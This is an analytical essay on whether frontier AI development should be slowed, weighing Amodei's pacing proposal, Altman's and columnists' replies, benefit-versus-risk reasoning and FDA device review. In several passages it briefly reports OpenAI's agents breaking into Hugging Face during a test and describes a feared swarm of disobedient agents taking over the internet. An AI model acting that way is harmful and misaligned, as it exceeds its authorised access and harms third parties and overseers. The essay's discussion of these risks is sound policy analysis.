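The argument became prominent again in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Two things had convinced him. The first was that AI models have begun to help build their successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach. It did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of equally disobedient agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability for this.

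Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

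He says that pacing does not mean halting. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

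The essay also begins with benefits. Amodei says in the first paragraph that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Critics who reply that AI could cure diseases are therefore repeating a point he already made. In 2024 he had explained why he usually talks more about risks.

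Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the idea as a Cold War playbook.

### Two columnists reply

On 16 September the commentator John Stossel responded to Amodei in a column for Townhall, a conservative American website, drawing on Alex Epstein, a writer known for defending fossil fuels. Epstein says that opponents of AI deny its huge benefits, exaggerate its hazards and ignore ways to solve them. That may be true of some protesters, but it is not true of Amodei, who affirms the benefits and whose essay is mostly about ways to solve the hazards.

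Stossel grants that AI might kill or imprison people but says specialists think this unlikely. He then turns to electricity prices, jobs and the cooling water that data centres use, which was 0.04 percent of American consumption in 2024. He may well be right about the water. But Amodei's reason for slowing down was the Hugging Face breach, which Stossel doesn't mention, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the column had dealt with the main worry.

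He has two better points. The first is that new technology has served people well in the past despite predictions of ruin. This is good evidence against panic, though much of that record depends on people who insisted on safety. The second is that a slowdown in the United States alone would let China take the lead. This is a serious objection to a one-sided pause, but it applies less to Amodei, who shares the worry and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

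Ten days later a Townhall column on medical AI made the argument with more evidence. It starts with a good point from an emergency doctor, who complains that people use the same word for the software that flags a lung nodule, the tool that writes up his notes, the sepsis alarm, and the frontier models behind warnings of cyberattacks and engineered germs. The columnist concludes that these systems are not interchangeable and ends the column with the words "Don't slow down AI".

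That ending groups together the systems the columnist has just distinguished. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that nobody should slow medical AI because of what frontier models might do. Amodei had not asked for medical AI to be slowed. Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI* reports that Anthropic later said in reply to Altman that its proposals apply only to the most advanced models.

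The column's figures need to be sorted in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. These are the separable kind of benefit, and they also show that a large industry can grow under a regulator that reviews products before sale. The columnist also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save American healthcare $200 billion to $360 billion a year. The economists who produced it in 2023 counted uses of technology that already existed, so slowing frontier development would not prevent those savings.

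A quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients came to harm in a single month, and reviewers judged 43 percent of the harm preventable. If each affected patient was harmed once, roughly one patient in nine suffered preventable harm. This baseline is a powerful reason to want better tools, but it doesn't show how much of the harm AI would prevent.

One example does count against slowing frontier development. In September OpenAI described researchers using a frontier general-purpose model to look for new antibiotics. This benefit may depend on continued frontier development, since researchers might find drugs with the next model that they can't find with this one. A slowdown would let them keep using the current model but delay the next, and some patients could die waiting for the drugs it would have helped find.

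Amodei can't dismiss this harm, because his own forecast implies that it is large. If AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, postponing the cures by a year or two would lead to a great many deaths. His case for pacing has to be that the extra time reduces risk enough to justify the delay, or that careful companies would lose much less than a year of medical progress. Formal models of delay try to quantify that trade-off.

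### What Altman would accept

In an interview published by Politico on 4 October 2026, Brendan Bordelon asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how his outlook differed from Amodei's. Altman replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it as they choose. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Altman would refuse a trade in which society made sure there were no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad.

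Altman then made an exception, but press accounts of it differ. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, he "doesn't buy into" the really catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, which would mean he doubts they exist. Sunil reports that he does not accept those risks. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as unwilling to "accept really catastrophic risk", which would mean he takes the risk seriously and refuses to run it.

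The confusion is understandable, since "I don't accept that risk" can mean either that the speaker doubts the risk exists or that he refuses to tolerate it. Almost everything else Altman has said supports the second reading. He wrote "This is unacceptable" in a September post about losing control of AI, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that on a podcast he named loss of control as one of two ways AI could go really wrong, the other being that one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. He also told Fortune that a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable and that no laboratory had solved alignment, as Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports.

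Read properly, Altman's argument is better than Stossel's. He counts harms as well as benefits and says which harms he would not accept in exchange for the benefits. But "orders of magnitude more good stuff than bad stuff" compares how often people do good and bad things, and the size of the harm matters as much as the number of bad acts. Suppose people use a model for 10,000 good deeds worth one unit each and for ten bad ones. If nine of the bad ones do one unit of harm each and the tenth is an attack that does 20,000, the total harm is about twice the benefit. Altman's exception for catastrophes keeps his argument from failing in this way, so a lot depends on where he draws the line. Almost everybody would turn down a 10 percent chance of extinction. It is harder to say whether a 1 percent chance would be tolerable, or one in a thousand, and who should decide.

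Amodei didn't offer the trade that Altman refuses. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero. Altman has endorsed pacing, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* notes that he supports tougher rules in some areas. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should be able to use powerful models. Altman objects to a single laboratory in San Francisco keeping the technology and handing out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off" in Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. That fear is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether somebody should test the models first.

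### Who gains

Andreessen's firm makes money if AI companies grow quickly. Vance represents a government that wants American companies to lead. Altman supports broad access on principle, but his company also earns more when more people use its models.

The people asking for caution have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down together, the leader may well stay in front. Anthropic's partial answer, according to Mediafax, is that the rules should slow the companies that build the most advanced systems while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

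A speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false, and the claim should still be tested against the evidence. Interest is a good reason to check the facts that a speaker controls or can slant. Waymo profits from its crash figures, but anyone can check the crash counts. Altman's claim of "orders of magnitude" is harder to trust, mainly because no one has the data to test it.

People's interests do matter in deciding who should be in charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, raised a similar objection against Altman, rejecting the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide about safety for everyone else. A person can think Amodei is right about the danger, or Altman is right about the benefits, and still want somebody else to decide.

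### Three demands

How well "AI saves lives" works as a reply depends on what the other person has asked for.

Some people want to stop all AI. Stossel quotes protesters who shout, "Stop AI or we're all going to die!" Taken literally, the demand covers driverless cars and mammogram readers, and the benefits of those systems are a strong reply. Going by Waymo's record, a ban on its cars alone would have meant more than 800 extra injury crashes. But someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction could consistently accept those crashes and still want the ban, so the reply succeeds only if the protesters are wrong about the danger. Many protesters probably mean only frontier models when they say "AI", and a ban on those would still allow driverless cars.

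Amodei also rejects calls to stop AI development. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A much more modest demand is that developers test frontier models before release. The lives saved by AI are hardly an argument against this, because the mammogram reader and OpenAI's previous model both keep working while OpenAI tests its next model. The only loss is the extra benefit the new model would have provided during the test. Suppose an AI assistant catches 50 prescribing errors a week in a group of hospitals and its successor would catch 55. An eight-week test of the successor would mean 40 more missed errors. A speaker who says the test would "deprive hospitals of AI" suggests a loss of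 440, eleven times the actual figure.

Testing still causes some delay, which grows if a test drags on or regulators keep adding requirements. A test can also do harm directly, as the Hugging Face breach showed. These are reasons to make tests quick and well contained. They would justify abandoning tests only if someone showed that tests find too little to be worth even a short delay, and a list of medical successes doesn't show that.

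The third demand is to admit that AI does net harm. Evidence from roads and hospitals shows that this is false for some systems, so anyone who claims it about AI in general has to explain what outweighs the benefits of those systems. But a list of benefits can't prove that AI does net good, since the balance is undecided even within cybersecurity. Nobody knows the overall balance, and it matters less than people think, because a government deciding about a particular model needs to know about that model.

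### The same mistakes by critics

Critics of Altman's interview made most of the same moves in reverse. Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* lists what "bad things" might mean, from wrong cancer diagnoses and fatal drug interactions to dead pedestrians and rogue agents. This again pools different systems and judges them all by the worst. The article also raises the question of how many patients would die or fall ill while medical AI improves, but not how many do so now without it. Counting only harms is as misleading as counting only benefits. In Sweden, AI-supported mammogram screening found more of women's cancers, and critics who treat AI diagnosis as a menace have to account for that result.

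Tom's Guide weighed the prospect of catastrophe against the chance to "shave some time off our workflows each day", as if office convenience were AI's only benefit. This makes caution seem to have no downside. It also makes the argument easy to rebut for people like the medical columnist, who can point to 1,614 devices.

Some critics misrepresented what Altman had said. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected furious reactions to the phrase "some bad things" without mentioning that he had ruled out catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things would include mass extinction, which Altman had excluded in the same interview. The pollster Adam Carlson complained that Altman talked about accepting bad things "without specifying exactly what you mean". This was a fairer criticism, because people can't agree to a risk that nobody has described to them.

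### Solutionism, and a patient who would wait

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, argues for a position that accepts both halves. His 2023 essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published on his blog The Roots of Progress, addresses people who love technology and are tempted to dismiss fears about AI. He advises them to admit the risks, look for more of them, and work out how to solve them. He calls this *solutionism* and contrasts it with the views of complacent optimists, who dismiss risk, and defeatist pessimists, who want progress to stop.

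Crawford's main argument is that safety is a product of progress. The first cars had no seat belts, and X-ray technicians worked without shielding until many of them lost their hands. People made these technologies safe, but usually after others had died. In the 20th century, they began to test drugs and inspect buildings before people used them, which he regards as rational. As people escaped cholera and mine collapses, they had more reason to expect a new technology to start out safe. This is the best answer to Stossel's appeal to history, because the good record that Stossel cites includes the drug trials and building codes.

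Crawford is wary of regulation. He blames an obsession with safety for holding back nuclear power and delaying lifesaving treatments, and he warns that companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. He fears that an agency demanding proof of safety for every AI system would hold back AI as he thinks regulators held back nuclear power. He prefers the American approach to driverless cars, which let companies put them on the road cautiously and in steps. He also makes the tactical argument that people who dismiss risks lose credibility, and that if they offer no solution, the public will adopt someone else's.

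Crawford's position is attractive but incomplete. He wants people to identify risks in order to find solutions, without slowing or stopping progress. Sometimes, though, a danger arrives before anyone finds a solution. A solutionist must then either slow down or go ahead without one, and solutionism doesn't specify which to choose. Amodei's essay can be read as solutionism by someone who thinks the time to choose has come. Crawford wrote three years earlier, when the systems in question were mostly chatbots and image generators, so his essay doesn't settle whether he would agree.

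People who make the cost-of-delay argument usually do so on behalf of patients, but some patients disagree with it. In June 2026 the computer scientist Emma Pierson wrote in The Atlantic that she wants AI to slow down, even though she could benefit from a cancer cure discovered by AI. Her essay is a useful reply to the suggestion that only healthy people with nothing to lose would ask for delay. Her personal stake doesn't prove her right, just as an investor's profit doesn't prove him wrong. Someone with a few months to live might reasonably make the opposite choice, and a slowdown would make that person wait too.

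## Reasons for treating benefit and risk as two questions

Emma Pierson can consistently want to slow down a technology that might help to cure her, because whether AI does good and whether it is dangerous are different questions. People who worry about AI risk have six main reasons for keeping the two apart, some much stronger than others. A difficulty for all of them is that anyone deciding what to do about a particular system needs both answers.

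### One machine can prevent harm and cause it

The claims that AI prevents some harm and that AI causes some harm can both be true, just as aspirin prevents heart attacks in some people and causes stomach bleeding in others.

Prominent people have sometimes argued as if AI's benefits counted against concerns about its risks. Oren Etzioni (2016), then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who argue against AI are "arguing against safer cars".

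Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared his complaint to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They also said the complaint did not fit its main target, Nick Bostrom, who expects a wonderful future if people succeed in controlling AI. Etzioni's short published response did not address the comparison.

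Etzioni counted the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI in his article. His main claim was that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. In that context, his remark about medical errors can be read as a complaint about one-sided forecasts, which is reasonable when a forecaster has left out the benefits. But the remark is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

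Waymo's injury record is harder to separate this way, because the 82 percent reduction is already a net effect. It counts every injury crash involving a Waymo car, including any that the software caused. For injuries on surface streets, then, one measurement covers both benefit and risk, and keeping the questions apart would mean ignoring the best evidence available. But the measurement covers both only because Waymo's analysts counted the harm along with the benefit, and it still leaves out the cars that drove past stopped school buses. Nobody has a comparable count for a frontier model.

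### Benefits that don't need the risky system

Separable benefits, such as the cancers a mammogram-reading AI finds, don't depend on frontier models, so a rule covering only those models leaves them intact. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a very broad version of this claim in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He wants people to avoid building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and to build "Tool AI" that stays under human control. He thinks such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. To speed up medicine, for example, he would give existing biologists and chemists better tools instead of filling a data centre with artificial scientists.

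Drug discovery is a good test of this because it is the benefit people most often expect from frontier models. The most advanced example so far supports Aguirre's view. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and that current medicines can slow but not reverse. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company used PandaOmics to choose the protein for the drug to act on and Chemistry42 to generate the molecule. Both are purpose-built tools. In an earlier trial, patients who took 60 milligrams a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks.

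The early result is the company's own account, and the larger trial may not confirm it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in this trial, which is due to enrol 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if things go well. Holding back the next frontier model for a year would probably not lengthen that wait, which comes from the time it takes to treat patients and observe the results.

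Newer work depends more on general models. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025), a review, describes agents built on large language models that help run real drug discovery projects, and claims that they have cut some work from months to hours. *MADDIE* (2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinates four specialist agents, including one that looks for promising molecules and one that plans how to make them. Across 50 protein targets, the system beat general-purpose language models by a wide margin. Agents of this kind usually run on a general language model, so a specialised system can depend on a general model even when it outperforms general models used alone.

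As with the search for antibiotics, delaying the next frontier model would hurt this work only if that model could do something useful that today's can't. The evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) argues that frontier models still struggle with many basic tasks in biology and chemistry, and that reliable agents will need stronger models. Wijaya (2026), in *Beyond SMILES*, tested six drug discovery systems on 15 kinds of task and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Four frontier models reasoned about peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, about as well as they did about ordinary small-molecule drugs, but none of the six systems used this ability. If Wijaya is right, better software around today's models would help more than a new model. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) also suggests that missing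 information, such as why a colleague prepared a protein in a certain way, may hold agents back more than a lack of knowledge. It leaves open whether to use specially trained or general models.

Amodei makes the best case against separability in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on AI's benefits. He expects powerful AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, and he calls it a common misconception that AI's role in biology is to analyse data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new measuring or editing technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they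 could use it to edit genes.

If Amodei is right, the largest medical benefits come from the kind of AI that people worry about most, and no set of narrow tools can replace it. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without AGI and calls that "a real cost". Amodei accepts that cells grow at a fixed speed and that human trials can take years, so even a brilliant virtual biologist would have to wait for results. Mammogram readers and Waymo's cars are clear cases of benefits that don't depend on the AI people worry about most, and much of today's drug discovery probably doesn't either, but a tenfold increase in major discoveries would.

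Separability also doesn't make the narrow system safe. A reader commenting on *the costs of caution*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, wrote that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would already threaten civilisation. That may be an overstatement, but narrow protein-design software has already produced altered versions of harmful proteins that DNA screening missed. A rule that covered only general-purpose models would not address that danger.

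### Who carries the risk

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an *externality*. A factory that saves money by dumping waste into a river can sell cheaper goods, while fishermen downstream lose their catch. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes AI risk this way in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He thinks companies that want to speed up AI can profit even if the risks fall on everyone, and he compares them with fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide.

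Thalidomide shows that adding up benefits can mislead when different people bear the harm. Around 1960 many pregnant women took it for nausea, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. The mothers got some relief and the companies made sales, but the children gained nothing that could make up for the injury. Doctors now use the drug to treat a blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy during treatment. People made those rules because they considered who would bear the harm as well as how much good the drug did.

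AI is a harder example because a catastrophe would also harm the people who profit from the technology. A company's shareholders would face the same chance of dying in a global disaster as anyone else, but they also collect the profits, so a gamble that is bad for most people can look reasonable to them. Bengio doubts that fear for their own lives would make them careful enough, because the risks are so uncertain that developers can easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time.

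The people at risk have also not agreed to it. Another commenter on *the costs of caution* asked whether you would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Almost everybody would refuse if the plane were going to an ordinary country, but more might accept if it were going to a world without disease or poverty. The commenter worried most that with AI, everybody has to board. Altman says the world should accept "some bad things" in return for AI's benefits, but he doesn't say whether the people who suffer them will be the ones who gain.

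An economist could object that benefits spill over too. The inventor of a vaccine earns only a small part of what it is worth to the world. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Jones and Summers that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least four dollars to society on average, and perhaps more than 20. If AI research has similar returns, companies may do too little of it, and Bengio's externality is only one of the two to consider.

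This is a good objection to anyone who treats every outside effect of AI as harm. But the estimate is an average over ordinary research, so it is weak evidence about the rare project that could do damage on a huge scale. A government can also deal with both spillovers at once. For example, it can fund vaccine research because the benefits spread, and still require laboratories to contain the viruses. The point about who bears the harm therefore still holds, but it is a reason to record each group's gains and losses separately, not to ignore the gains.

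### Benefits that depend on precautions

Many of the people who are most hopeful about AI attach a condition to their hopes. Shah and colleagues, for example, say that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks provided that people take precautions. Strictly, this leaves open whether the benefits would still outweigh the risks without precautions, and anyone who believes they would needs another argument.

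Amodei's optimism has a similar condition. He says his 2024 essay describes a world in which everything goes right, and he calls the risks the only thing standing between people and a good future. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 sequel, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that humanity is far from certain to get through.

Russell makes the stronger claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that there will be no benefits if people fail to manage the risks. His example is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave it up or announced plans to. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

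Nuclear power is a hard example because people also use it to argue for the opposite conclusion. Amodei lists it among technologies whose impact has been substantially reduced by "regulations or misplaced fears." On that view, caution reduced the benefit more than the accidents did. Cost overruns and cheap gas also played a part, so the figures don't settle the matter. But Chernobyl made the fears much harder to calm, so someone who thinks the reaction was excessive still has a reason to want AI companies to avoid a disaster.

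Russell's "no benefits" claim, however, is true only of extinction or something close to it. Smaller disasters would reduce future benefits without eliminating them, and past benefits would still count. If an AI system caused a terrible accident next year, Waymo's cars would still have prevented the injuries they have prevented so far.

Shah and colleagues also warn against too much precaution. For most risks, such as crashes by self-driving cars, they recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy, which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems, and adding rules to address those that occur. Early rules can reduce benefits without making anybody safer. They make an exception for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because people can't wait for those to happen before acting. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion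 might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation.

Their example of a rule that did more harm than good is American airline regulation, whose removal brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. But the 1978 reform removed the government's control over fares and routes and left its safety powers in place, so it is weaker evidence against safety rules than it may seem. It shows that a government can drop one kind of rule and keep another, which is closer to an argument for considering each rule's purpose separately.

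### What customers pay for

Amodei gives four reasons why he usually talks more about AI's risks than its benefits. The first is that he thinks powerful market forces will bring many of the benefits whatever he says, whereas people's actions can greatly change the likelihood of the risks. The other three are about tone. He wants to avoid sounding like a propagandist for his own company, acting like a prophet leading people to salvation, or putting readers off with science fiction.

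Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI company $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. If only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company and its customers, a company that considers only its own finances will lose $5 million by paying for the measure. A rival that skips the measure can spend the $10 million on a better product. Both companies, however, already have a financial incentive to build products that customers will buy.

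Markets don't supply every benefit, though, and new antibiotics are a well-known exception. Doctors keep a new one in reserve to slow resistance, and patients take it for only a week or two, so its developer may earn very little. AI could make such drugs cheaper to find without making them more profitable. A reader of *the costs of caution* raised a related doubt that the owners of powerful AI would do much for the poor, since many poor people already die of diseases that doctors can cure. Amodei allows for such exceptions when he says that "many (not all)" of the benefits will come through the market. People who want the missing benefits should campaign for them directly, for example by asking governments to pay for antibiotics, because faster AI development alone won't supply them.

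The more serious objection is that market demand also produces some safety. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many of Anthropic's steps to prevent catastrophe have also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. An AI agent that ignores instructions is less useful to a business and may also be dangerous.

Customers pay mainly for safety that they can notice and that protects them. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its records, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face wasn't the customer. Commercial pressure therefore probably produces a fair amount of reliability but too little protection for everyone else.

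Amodei's reasoning has a limit that he doesn't mention in the essay. The idea that benefits will arrive anyway helps a researcher choose a career or a philanthropist decide what to fund, because one more person working on risk hardly slows the market. It is much less useful to a government considering a pause, which is meant to slow the market and would delay some of those benefits.

### Totals and margins

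A technology can do far more good than harm and still be worth making safer. The *total effect* of a technology is what it does compared with not having it at all. The *marginal effect* of a precaution is what changes when people take that extra step. A government needs to know the total effect to decide whether to ban a technology, and the marginal effect to decide whether to require another test.

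A hypothetical technology would save 1,000 people and kill 50 in its first year, for a net gain of 950 lives. A test before release could find the faults behind most of those deaths and reduce the number killed from 50 to 5. But the test would delay the release, so some people would die whom the technology would otherwise have saved.

| | Saved | Killed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
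| Test, with a delay that costs 10 lives | 990 | 5 | 985 |
| Test, with a delay that costs 60 lives | 940 | 5 | 935 |

The test is worth doing in the middle row, where it adds 35 lives to the net result, and a mistake in the last row, where it loses 15. The general rule is

marginal effect = deaths the test prevents − lives the delay costs

The test prevents 45 deaths, so it is worth doing as long as the delay causes fewer than 45 deaths. The technology does save 950 people on balance, but that total doesn't affect this comparison, so it isn't a reason to skip the test. People often treat it as one because most of them see the total first, in an advertisement or a headline.

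The same rule can also count against more caution. Suppose the first test leads to 10 deaths, and a second would lead to another 10 while cutting other deaths from 5 to 1. The second test would reduce the net number of lives saved from 985 to 979. A regulator who approved it because the first had succeeded would be making the same mistake as the people who quote the total.

The total benefit of a technology matters when deciding whether to delay it for a test, because the more lives it saves, the more are lost with each day of delay. If it saves 1,000 people a year, a four-day delay loses about 10 lives and a three-week delay about 60. A test that prevents 45 deaths would break even at a delay of about 16 days. If the technology saved 10,000 people a year, the same test would break even at less than two days. People who talk about the enormous benefits of AI are right that those benefits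 matter, but they matter because delay postpones them, so anyone who cites them has to estimate how long the delay would be.

The case for testing can also be stronger over a longer period, because the delay happens once, while a repaired fault may stay repaired for years. If the technology stays in use for ten years and the test prevents 45 deaths a year, it prevents 450 in total, which would justify a delay of up to about five months.

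In practice nobody has these numbers before release, and part of a test's purpose is to find them. The 50 deaths might be an average, with a 90 percent chance that the system kills nobody and a 10 percent chance that it kills 500. Most such tests would find nothing wrong, and an impatient company could point to many that had apparently been a waste of time. Testing would still be worthwhile on average if the burden of each test were small enough, because the one in ten that found the fault would prevent 500 deaths.

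### When caution costs more than it saves

The last row of the table also shows the main objection to treating benefit and risk as two questions. A body that looks only at risk would see deaths fall from 50 to 5 and count the test as a great success. Its records would not include the 60 people who died waiting, so it would not see that the public was worse off by 15 lives.

*The costs of caution* starts from the roughly 150,000 people who die in the world every day, and notes that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense have saved nearly all of them. The essay argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could provide hundreds of millions of biomedical scientists, compared with the tens of thousands of top ones today. Its writer hopes that such AI might let her grandparents, who are in their nineties, live longer than a few more years. She still wants developers to slow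 down, because she thinks the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is too high.

Aguirre replies to this worry by arguing that rushing is riskier than waiting. If people wait until they can build AGI safely, he says, almost everyone will still get the benefits, while a rushed attempt could end in disaster for all. "Almost everyone" is fair as a proportion, but at 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or roughly one in fifteen people now alive. AI would not have prevented all of these deaths, and some people would have died before any cure reached them, but a body concerned only with risk would leave all 550 million out.

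The philosopher Don Howard points out in *Apocalyptomania* that if people treat human extinction as infinitely bad, then any chance of it, however small, outweighs every possible benefit. He finds this absurd, since every innovation carries some tiny risk of an unimagined disaster. He is right about infinite values, but few proposals for caution depend on them. Bengio wants the chance of extinction to be vanishingly small, but he also says that a rational decision has to weigh the pros against the cons. He thinks it may be worth finding "the cure for cancer a bit later" in return for controlling the risks.

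The best reply to the objection is that people should separate the two questions when they gather evidence and combine them when they decide. The table needs one column for people saved and another for people killed, and whoever fills in one column shouldn't adjust it to suit the other. People can compare 935 with 950 only after both columns are filled in this way.

The objection does not weaken the logical reason, which never implied that benefits don't matter. The distinction between total and marginal effects also holds, and the objection depends on it. But that distinction counts as much against a regulator who ignores the harm caused by delay as against a company that quotes only its total effects, so it supports weighing the right quantities together more than it supports separating the two questions.

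Where it applies, the argument from separable benefits is the most useful reply, because a rule that doesn't restrict the benefit causes no deaths that a cautious regulator could overlook. The argument fails for benefits that depend on the next frontier model, and some future medicines may be among them.

The other three reasons hold only in a weaker form. The claim that benefits depend on precautions is true of dangers large enough to destroy most of the benefits, but it doesn't show that any particular test is worth the delay it causes. The point about market incentives is a good reason to pay some people to think only about risk, as long as somebody else makes the final decision. Bengio's point about externalities applies to regulators as well as companies, because the patients who die during a delay did not agree to it either, and whoever imposes the delay is seldom harmed by it.

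## How laws, standards and official reports handle the two questions

For decades, officials have dealt with machines that both protect and endanger people. Some weigh a product's benefits against its risks and make a single decision, while others write rules about the risks and leave buyers to judge the benefits. Weighing the two is easiest when the people who might benefit are also the ones who might be hurt.

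### One patient, one decision

US law tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh a new medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how its reviewers do this. They consider how large a benefit is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts, and they assess harms in the same way. For a diagnostic device, wrong answers count as harms because a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment and a missed disease can leave a patient without treatment that would have helped.

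One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have tried everything else. About 75 percent of them would benefit substantially, but the surgery would kill 1 percent. The trial stopped after a year, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts longer. The FDA would probably approve the implant anyway, since the patients have few or no alternatives, most would accept the risk, and specially trained surgeons could reduce it.

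An implant would be much harder to defend if someone invented a pill that worked equally well, even if the implant's own figures had not changed. Reviewers therefore consider what other treatments exist, and these serve as the baseline. The FDA also warns that a judgment can become outdated as treatments improve.

This method has two strengths that most arguments about AI lack. It accounts for the harm of delay, because reviewers ask what happens to patients if they refuse a device and tolerate more uncertainty about a new device that addresses an unmet need. It also accounts for consent. The FDA treats a risk as unreasonable only if no reasonable patients would accept it in return for the benefit. That standard works because the patient who agrees to the operation also bears the risk of dying from it.

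The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) records as last updated on 4 September, had 1,614 entries. The figure often appears in arguments as if the FDA had weighed 1,614 sets of benefits and risks. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, breaks it down by the route each device took to market:

| Route | AI devices | What the company has to show |
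|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| De Novo | 40 | A new kind of device, with low to moderate risk, is reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | 21 | A high-risk device is reasonably safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits against risks covers only the De Novo and premarket approval routes, which account for 61 of the 1,614 AI devices it has let onto the market, or fewer than 4 percent. The other 1,553 rely on a comparison with an earlier device, usually without new clinical trials. Repeating a full assessment for every similar X-ray tool would delay useful products, so this isn't necessarily lax. But the total number of devices is poor evidence of how much good they do.

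Companies have tried to shorten the common route further. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition covered programs that help to diagnose suspicious lesions, analyse images or move urgent scans up the queue, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the FDA's reasons as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale.

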